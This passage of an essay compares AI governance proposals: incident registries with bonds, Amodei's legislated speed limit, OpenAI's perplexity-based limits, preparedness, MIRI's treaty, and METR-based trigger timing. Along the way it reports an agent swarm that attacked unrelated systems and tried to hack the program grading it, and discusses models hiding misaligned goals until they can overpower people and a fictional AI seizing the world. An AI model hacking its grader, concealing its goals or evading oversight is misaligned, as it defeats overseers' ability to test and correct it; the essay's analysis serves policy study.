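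Plans also have to be credible. Mengesha suggests that companies with better plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Scores that change over time would affect how closely auditors examine a company and how much capital it must hold. Companies might also post bonds or buy insurance instruments, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when one of their declared triggers was met.

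Mengesha gives no figure for the bonds, but a rough calculation shows what they would have to achieve. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

chance of losing the bond × size of the bond > cost of acting.

Suppose withholding a new model would cost the company $2 billion. If the authority has an even chance of proving that the trigger was met, the bond must exceed $4 billion to deter release. If the chance is one in five, it must exceed $10 billion. Ambiguous triggers therefore require larger bonds, because it is harder to prove that they were met, and a company that writes its own triggers has an incentive to make them ambiguous.

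Mengesha expects resistance of this kind. Companies profit from speed, while the benefits of preparation are spread across society. Vague plans also preserve companies' bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A trigger that goes off too easily damages the system's credibility, and one that goes off too late lets harm build up. Monitoring also needs permanent staff. Openness about plans doesn't always produce restraint. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without such safeguards.

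Mengesha replies that people should compare the registry with the present lack of coordination, not with a guarantee. Other fields have similar arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so that nobody has to argue about words during an emergency. This argument is convincing for accidents such as the theft, because everyone involved wants to contain the damage, but it is much weaker when the company that has to act would profit from doing nothing.

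### A legal speed limit on AI research

A registry can speed up the response, but the time available also depends on how fast AI improves. The best-known proposal for slowing it comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In June 2026, he asked for mandatory tests of the most capable models and wrote that stricter regulation might become necessary if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly.

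His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was a fear that this process, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) supports the first reason, reporting that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

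His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack into the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported earlier calls to slow down. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. Current models, in his view, provide much more evidence about how AI goes wrong. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before the critical capabilities arrive, he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk. His argument resembles the pathways planners' reason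 for postponing a large dike, since delay is worthwhile only if one learns something in the meantime.

He set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned part of this into an outline for legislation with five principles. For the first four, the table follows the text quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For the fifth, it follows the account in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* by the technology commentator Parekh (2026).

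| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check that safety practices work as the company describes them |
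| Speed limit | A new model that is significantly more capable cannot help to improve later frontier models until a waiting period is over |
| Pacing the frontier | A qualified agency stops models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

Parekh points out that the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models. Amodei earlier considered a cap on the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. He also wants federal law to leave the states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness.

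The speed limit is the most novel of the five. Amodei observes that companies have used AI for years in modest ways, such as writing code that filters data, and that nobody needs to forbid this. But an AI system might also build its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks that this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, would separate these two cases, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has already voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

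A 60-day wait before each new model delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that research goes 1.5 times as fast with each new model as with the one before. In 60 days of waiting, researchers do with the old model what they would have done in 40 days with the new one, so the company loses 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations.

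Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result using the AI Futures Project's much fuller model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI, meaning AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses rely on the same group's modelling, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland also assumes, generously to the proposal, that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Under Amodei's wording, a company might release a series of modest upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the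 last, and never have to wait.

These figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. He can reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that the wait has another purpose. He calls it "a control rod", after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction in check, and says that it would stop the automation of research from accelerating out of control. Even if the end date moved only a little, evaluators would have two or three months to study each model before it began to shape the next. That is useful if they can find dangerous traits in that time, but a flaw that takes a year to discover would still pass into the next generation.

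Amodei rejects a complete pause because slowing down has costs. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that it is possible to build it safely, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed, and thinks the slowdown must last many years because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law cannot provide enough time and the two countries will probably need an agreement.

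Amodei also expects good practices to spread without compulsion. He argues that when a company adopts one, it attracts staff, and competitors copy it to avoid losing them. He says this has often happened because recruits told the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that a company must stay near the front of the field to have this influence in full, and that this pushes its competitors to develop AI faster too. Amodei acknowledges this tension, which is one reason to want the speed limit in law, where it would bind every company at once.

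### Shared limits and perplexity

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the need for people to remain in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose two principles, summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want the companies to follow the same rules so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind.

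A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers run the model on text that was not in its training data and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over these tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

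For example, suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and their average is 0.69. The perplexity is e to the power 0.69, or 2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques for making AI useful draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict. New and surprising abilities arise mainly when prediction improves, so a measure of prediction should reflect general progress, including abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. He proposes that developers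 agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

For an adaptive planner, perplexity has some of the advantages that made the average height of spring tides a better signpost than the number of barrier closures. It is a single number, and developers can measure it even when specific dangers are still difficult to test for. But engineers on the Thames know how the height of the tide affects the number of closures, whereas nobody has a comparable rule connecting perplexity to dangerous abilities. Pachocki says he does not know what the next abilities will be.

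Perplexity also reflects only pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed this progress, much as a rule based on computing power would.

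Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with −ln p adding up to 90 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other divides it into 150, its log-perplexity is 0.60, so it looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need a common test text that no company had trained on, whereas OpenAI's scores come from its own private code.

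The scores also show that a perplexity limit might give little warning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but only about seven weeks at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. If the acceleration is real, a trigger set in 2025 based on past trends would have had the same fault as the +0.30 m trigger for the dike.

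Most criticism of OpenAI's proposal concerns what it leaves out. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a comment on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on Pachocki, who names a range of scores and an example milestone, though neither yet amounts to a trigger. Parekh notes that Amodei wants Congress to act and wants an agency that can stop a training run, while OpenAI names no role for government. Yet companies may be unable to agree on limits by themselves, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, as Amodei wrote in September.

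Publishing the scores also has a drawback, because it shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki acknowledges this but considers the need for shared safety measures more important. Mowshowitz thinks that scores from one company's successive models are useful even if nobody can compare them with another company's, and he wants every leading developer to publish them. This seems right, but it is a better argument for using perplexity as a signpost to monitor progress than for using it to set a common limit.

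### Preparing to absorb failure

The proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI can work only if other developers also slow down. The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published at RAND in April 2026, does not require this. They do not want US policy to depend on either winning a race to advanced AI or slowing it down.

Adaptive planners are used to preparing for harm they cannot prevent. A town that cannot control its river can move its hospital uphill and keep boats ready. For AI, similar measures might include manual controls for power grids, hospitals that can work without the internet, and spare capacity to make vaccines. These would help in an attack by a hostile state or criminal group, or an accident with a domestically developed model, so a government can justify them without deciding which is most likely.

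Mengesha's case for the registry includes an argument for this kind of preparation. Mengesha writes that even prevention that works about 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex society. If 100 dangerous incidents each have an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A society that cannot recover from failures must rely entirely on preventing them and will have few opportunities to learn from small ones.

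As with any insurance, the government pays for equipment and staff that may stand idle, and voters may not notice the disasters that never became serious. Preparations also take years, so a government that expects dangerous AI within two years can finish only some of them. The main objection is that no preparation is enough for some failures. Backup generators in hospitals, for example, would not help people who had permanently lost control of the world's most capable AI systems. Mengesha similarly accepts that, for risks to humanity's survival, preventive spending is still the best use of money in expectation. Supporters of riding it out can answer that many failures will be much smaller, and that a country can prepare for them without anyone else's consent.

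### Slowing down or riding it out

A government could adopt parts of all four modifications. Slowing development would even give it time to build the generators and vaccine plants. But money, staff and political attention are limited. To choose where to put most of them, a government has to judge how many AI failures it could recover from and how much it can influence the speed of development.

A simple calculation separates these questions. Let R be the expected loss from failures that society could recover from, and U the expected loss from failures that it could not. Suppose that riding it out would remove all of R and none of U, and that slowing down would remove a share s of both. Slowing down then does more good if

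s × (R + U) > R.

If rivals complied with a slowdown and it halved both kinds of loss, it would be the better choice whenever U was larger than R. If they ignored it and it removed only a tenth of each, U would have to be more than nine times R. Amodei and Lifland think U is very large, and Lifland also thinks s will be small without an agreement with China. Someone who doubts that such an agreement is possible, and who mostly expects disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a long power cut, would reasonably prefer to prepare for them. Neither side has good figures for U, R or s.

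The two strategies can also undermine each other. A country that slows down alone may still have to survive a failure of a rival's model, which its own evaluators have never seen. Spending on protection may make rapid development look safer than it is and weaken support for limits. A town's flood preparations don't make the river rise faster, but companies and politicians may well take more risks once they feel protected.

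The modifications also conflict over openness. The registry depends on companies and agencies revealing how they would respond, and shared limits depend on developers revealing their progress. A government preparing to survive a hostile AI attack would want to keep its weak points secret, even from infrastructure companies abroad whose plans should match its own. Mengesha allows for restricted access to the plans, but the more people the authority excludes, the fewer contradictions like the one between the developer and the cloud provider will be found.

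Planning for several actors is hard to combine with a law that limits the speed of AI development. Roelich and Giesekam look for actions that suit each actor's motives, and add advocacy where the motives are missing. Amodei's law would compel companies to wait when their commercial interest is to go ahead. Persuasion could take years in the construction industry, but AI may allow only months. The British case is still a useful warning for whoever drafts the law. If one agency sets the waiting period, another tests the models and a third controls the chip supply, responsibility could end up with none of them, as it did for embodied emissions.

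Even people who agree on slowing down disagree about what to limit. Amodei and OpenAI favour capability thresholds, which would let a company proceed once it has matching safeguards. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He writes that one difficulty with thresholds is that the science of assessing AI risk is too immature to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. A cap would leave less room for such judgements, but it would restrict careful and careless companies alike, which is why Amodei prefers thresholds.

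The AI Futures Project comes closest to combining the two strategies in one sequence. According to Lifland, its preferred course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, American companies would resume development, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China by other means. This is an adaptive pathway with one transfer station, and the signpost is the Chinese government's intentions. Lifland does not say how long the talks should continue before they count as failed, and each month of waiting would shrink the American lead.

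## The view that some steps must be ruled out in advance

The plans of Amodei, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project would all let companies continue building more capable AI in some way. Other people want governments to forbid the most dangerous step before any warning arrives. They argue that adaptive planning works only if planners survive their mistakes, as London's planners do, and that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI might leave nobody to correct the plan.

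The best-known version of this argument is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They want an international treaty that stops all countries from building superintelligence.

### Why failure may teach nothing

In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Fifteen of the next sixteen missions worked. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares use this case to argue that learning from failure requires surviving it and understanding the system well enough to find the fault, as NASA did. When an AI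 model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without discovering what caused it.

They also doubt that smaller AI failures will prepare anyone for the large one. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the harm done so far gives little indication of how close the danger is. Any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system and may lead people to the wrong remedy. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which examines pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, also concludes that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response.

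### The argument in four premises

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the book's argument into four premises, all of which must be true for it to hold.

**Superintelligence is reachable with current techniques.** Capability has grown with computing power and data, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no barrier to further growth. Barrett and colleagues accept the past trend but leave open whether it will continue to superintelligence. The premise looks stronger now than when the book came out. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, describes its fictional AI, Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's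 model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Sable goes on to take over the world and Claude has not, so an AI can evidently have this ability without being as dangerous as Sable.

**Such an AI would not share human goals.** A training program adjusts billions of numbers until a language model performs well, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces systems that act as if they want things, as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Evolution favoured people who had children, yet people crave ice cream, and training may likewise leave an AI with goals nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an AI that was indifferent to people could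 still be lethal.

The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments with CoinRun, a simple computer game, AI agents pursued the wrong goal once their surroundings changed. But Barrett and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether such results apply to language models. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers to pause the process, run tests and make changes.

**It would overpower people.** Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The superintelligence could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use strategies nobody had thought of. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would close some of the routes Sable takes, and that other AI systems could watch for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody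 would know how to keep those systems on the human side either.

**Extinction allows no second attempt**, and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its makers') would hide the conflict until people could no longer stop it. The case against adaptive planning depends most on this premise. If the other three premises were true but dangerous systems were detectable early, a government could monitor them, set a trigger for a halt, and stop development in time.

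Kraus objects that the book never explains why there would be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI past the point of no return. Without such a break, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is like testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars. Kraus thinks they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability, but concealment would have the same effect. If each model behaved well until one was strong enough to win, tests would give no useful warning even if ability rose smoothly. Barrett and colleagues consider the assumption of concealment accurate enough to reason with, citing evidence that models can already recognise their situation.

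A conclusion that depends on four plausible premises can still be unlikely. If each premise is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. At 70% each it falls to 24%, and at 50% to 6%. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident in their conclusion than these figures suggest, but the case for a ban does not require their confidence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's technical governance team asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, which is about what four premises at 56% each would give.

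Barrett and colleagues point out that a government deciding whether to sign a treaty also needs reason to believe that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that it is needed now. The book argues for these two claims much less fully.

### Driving in fog

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that slowing down is not enough. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes a car travelling at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with a driver who has no idea where the edge is. Häggström likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, and said the only sensible thing is to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, he lowered his estimate of the slowdown further.

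If the edge is 10 km ahead, the car reaches it in just under seven minutes at 90 km/h and in twelve minutes at 50 km/h. Slowing down gains the driver about five minutes, which help only if the fog lifts in that time. Amodei expects his extra year or two to be enough.

Drivers in ordinary fog, however, slow down until they can brake within the distance they can see, which is the dike formula applied to a road. They need to stop only if they can see nothing. Häggström's conclusion therefore depends on how thick the fog is. A speed limit makes sense if evaluators can tell from today's models what the next generation will do. If a dangerous model can pass every test, slowing down will not let them see the danger.

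*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) also gives a simpler example about stakes. A taxi driver offers to jump a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers have 40 years left to live, each would give up 146 days of expected life to save five minutes. The example shows that a small probability of losing everything can outweigh a near-certain gain, but the promised gains from AI are much larger than five minutes.

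### The proposed treaty

MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty after members of Congress, among others, asked for concrete proposals. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its first article forbids countries from building such a system or permitting "activities that materially advance toward ASI". The draft covers these earlier steps because nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

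The main limits are on the computation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report to a new international agency, which can refuse or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

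Developers used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, so the limit is below what companies were already using. Countries would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into sites that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could train a modest model, reaching 10²² operations in a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban.

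The treaty also restricts research into better training methods. If a country appears to be building superintelligence, other countries could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres, whether or not it has signed the treaty. MIRI says its numbers are guesses that need further study.

### Errors on both sides

Barrett and colleagues used the treaty to test their method, in which decision-makers set out what they need to understand before approving a risky AI system. The table gives their account of what happens if a government chooses wrongly, and whether it can reverse the choice.

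| Decision | Consequence if wrong | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and halt development | The country loses economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that do not sign | Withdraw and start again |
| Do not sign | Human extinction | Sign later |

The last column makes the two choices look more alike than they are. A government can sign later only if the fatal failure has not yet happened. Signing is also harder to undo than the table shows, because MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and to give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. Other countries may still attack its AI projects after it withdraws.

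The paper also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their book that developers will keep using today's training methods, although other methods might produce safer systems. It adds that they leave out catastrophes that do not require superintelligence, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

Barrett and colleagues then sort systems by how well anyone can check claims about them. Engineers can test an existing machine directly, and licensing authorities routinely approve designs that nobody has built, because similar machines exist. Superintelligence has no predecessors and no mature theory, so nobody can check a claim about it, or the argument for that claim, against experience. For such cases the paper recommends decisions that increase understanding, through step-by-step development or gradual deployment. This is good advice for the paper's other example, a coding assistant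 in a robot factory. For superintelligence, it depends on people being able to take the steps safely and learn from them, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could answer every serious doubt about the book's argument. Proving that a superintelligence was safe would be at least as hard, given the extreme confidence they say is required. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends largely on which side has the burden of proof.

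### Objections to a ban

A limit set well below the point of danger can prevent harm even if nobody knows exactly where that point is, though critics can call any such limit arbitrary. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits computation instead. Governments have agreed to round-number limits before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons in 1974. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions.

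That answers the objection that the limit is arbitrary better than the worry that it is in the wrong place. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty would stop people from heavily retraining these models, but a better way of prompting one could make it more capable without any training. MIRI's agency could watch for such discoveries and tighten other limits, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

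A ban would also delay benefits. Barrett and colleagues mention that a cure for cancer and fusion power might arrive many years later. The draft lets the agency approve exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if two-thirds of its executive council agree. These exceptions would preserve specialised tools, but not discoveries that only a much more capable general system could make. If the ban lasted decades, people would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and for them the delay would be as irreversible as any accident. The case for a ban therefore has to rest on human extinction being worse than those deaths.

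Countries that do not sign a treaty might move ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that the recipe for powerful systems is simple and authoritarian states would carry on. He has since proposed seeking at least some coordination with those states. Abecassis, who works on MIRI's treaty proposals, replies that former enemies have formed defensive alliances against urgent shared threats. Such an alliance requires governments to agree about the threat, and a leader who thinks superintelligence would bring victory has no reason to join.

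MIRI credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without signing, and North Korea did so after withdrawing. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it could not survive one failure of a ban on superintelligence. Enforcing the ban could also start a war if it meant bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state. Supporters can fairly reply that even a ban with gaps would leave fewer people trying to build superintelligence than no ban.

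Adaptive planners also object that a permanent ban is as rigid as the fixed plans they gave up. MIRI's draft is less rigid than that. The head of the agency could change the training limits immediately in an emergency, although the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Tests on permitted models would inform later revisions, and the countries would hold a full review every three years, compared with every ten for the Thames planners.

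The prohibition itself is much harder to change, because an amendment fails if one country votes against it. MIRI chose this rule so that short-term pressure could not weaken the treaty. The draft also has no article on how AI development might one day continue, because MIRI expects countries to agree more easily on stopping than on what should follow. In adaptive planning terms, the pathway ends without a planned option to switch to another one.

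### Bans with conditions

In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory suggests a treaty under which countries would pause AI once their safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. MIRI's 2025 agreement would postpone superintelligence until developers had proper safeguards, potentially for decades. Both plans are adaptive, but while the evidence remains unclear, the first would let development continue and the second would keep superintelligence on hold.

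| Proposal | Default | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory's treaty | Development continues | Safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Development stops at each capability threshold | Developers show sufficient safeguards |
| MIRI's 2025 agreement | Superintelligence stays banned | Proper safeguards exist |
| Sanders' bill in the US Congress | Superintelligence stays banned permanently | Only a new law |

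Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a US bill that would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also seeks a ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. MIRI advises against merely preparing the power to shut down AI research later, because it doubts that the situation will become much clearer in time.

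Whether development continues or stops by default determines what happens when evaluators cannot reach a clear verdict. Suppose they examine ten new models and reach a clear verdict on six. Of the other four, three are harmless and one would cause an irreversible disaster. If development continues by default, companies release all four and the disaster follows. Stopping by default prevents the disaster but delays the three harmless models. The default also affects what companies want to find out. A company that may proceed until someone proves danger has little reason to look for it. If the company must instead wait, it has a strong reason to produce evidence of safety, including evidence that is weaker than it looks.

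Conditional bans still need a trigger for lifting them, and no one can measure whether risks are "unacceptable" or safeguards are "proper". The fourth premise makes the trigger especially hard to set, because if a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour in tests cannot justify ending the ban. Researchers would have to understand the models' inner workings well enough to detect a hidden goal. Until someone specifies how much understanding is enough, a conditional ban may last as long as an unconditional one.

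## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

Any plan to let AI development continue, or to lift a ban, under certain conditions relies on some warning. The warning helps only if it comes before the response has to begin. Planners could work out when to start on the dike by subtraction, because the sea rises by a similar amount each year. Measured AI abilities have tended to grow by a similar proportion in each period, so a trigger has to be set much further below the threshold.

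### Where the trigger belongs

Suppose that an ability doubles every d months and that a response takes L months from decision to effect. Whatever level the ability has when officials start, it will be 2^(L/d) times higher when they finish. If the response is to be ready when the ability reaches the threshold, then

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(L/d).

Suppose the response time L is 18 months, which is not long for a government that has to write rules, hire evaluators and check that companies have installed safeguards. If the ability doubles every 7 months, it doubles about 2.6 times during the response, so officials must start when it is at about a sixth of the threshold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times, and they must start when it is at 1/32 of the threshold.

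Both doubling times are METR estimates for the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure by timing human experts on software and research tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave the 3.6-month figure and reported that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours.

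Now suppose, purely for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. An official who believes in the seven-month rate will set the trigger at 27 hours, and one who believes in the 3.6-month rate will set it at 5 hours. If the faster rate is correct, the first official has 2.6 doublings left after the trigger, and these take about nine months instead of 18. In general,

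time available = L × (true doubling time ÷ assumed doubling time).

On these numbers, the first official would start work around the end of 2026. The second would have started a year earlier, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours. METR changed its tasks between those two readings, so the dates are rough. But with models at 27 hours and the threshold at 160 hours, any response that takes longer than about nine months is already too late.

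Nobody knows the real threshold, but this matters less than one might expect. A tenfold error would be absurd for a dike, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, an official who puts the threshold ten times too high loses about 12 months of warning. That is still a serious loss when the response takes 18 months.

Infrequent monitoring also delays the response. If officials check the signpost every six months, as Xavier's framework allows, the ability may have passed the trigger almost six months before anyone looks. The safe course is to treat the response as taking 24 months, which lowers the trigger from a thirty-second of the threshold to about a hundredth.

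### How fast AI is improving

The right doubling time is hard to pin down, even from METR's own figures.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Trigger for an 18-month response | Time left if officials had assumed 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 1/6 of the threshold | 18 months |
| Models since 2023, estimated in January 2026 | 4.3 months | 1/18 | 11 months |
| Models since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | 2.9 months | 1/71 | 7.5 months |
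| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1/32 | 9 months |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Although most of the models were the same, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. At that rate, a response that takes 18 months would have to start when the horizon reaches an eighteenth of the threshold, rather than a tenth.

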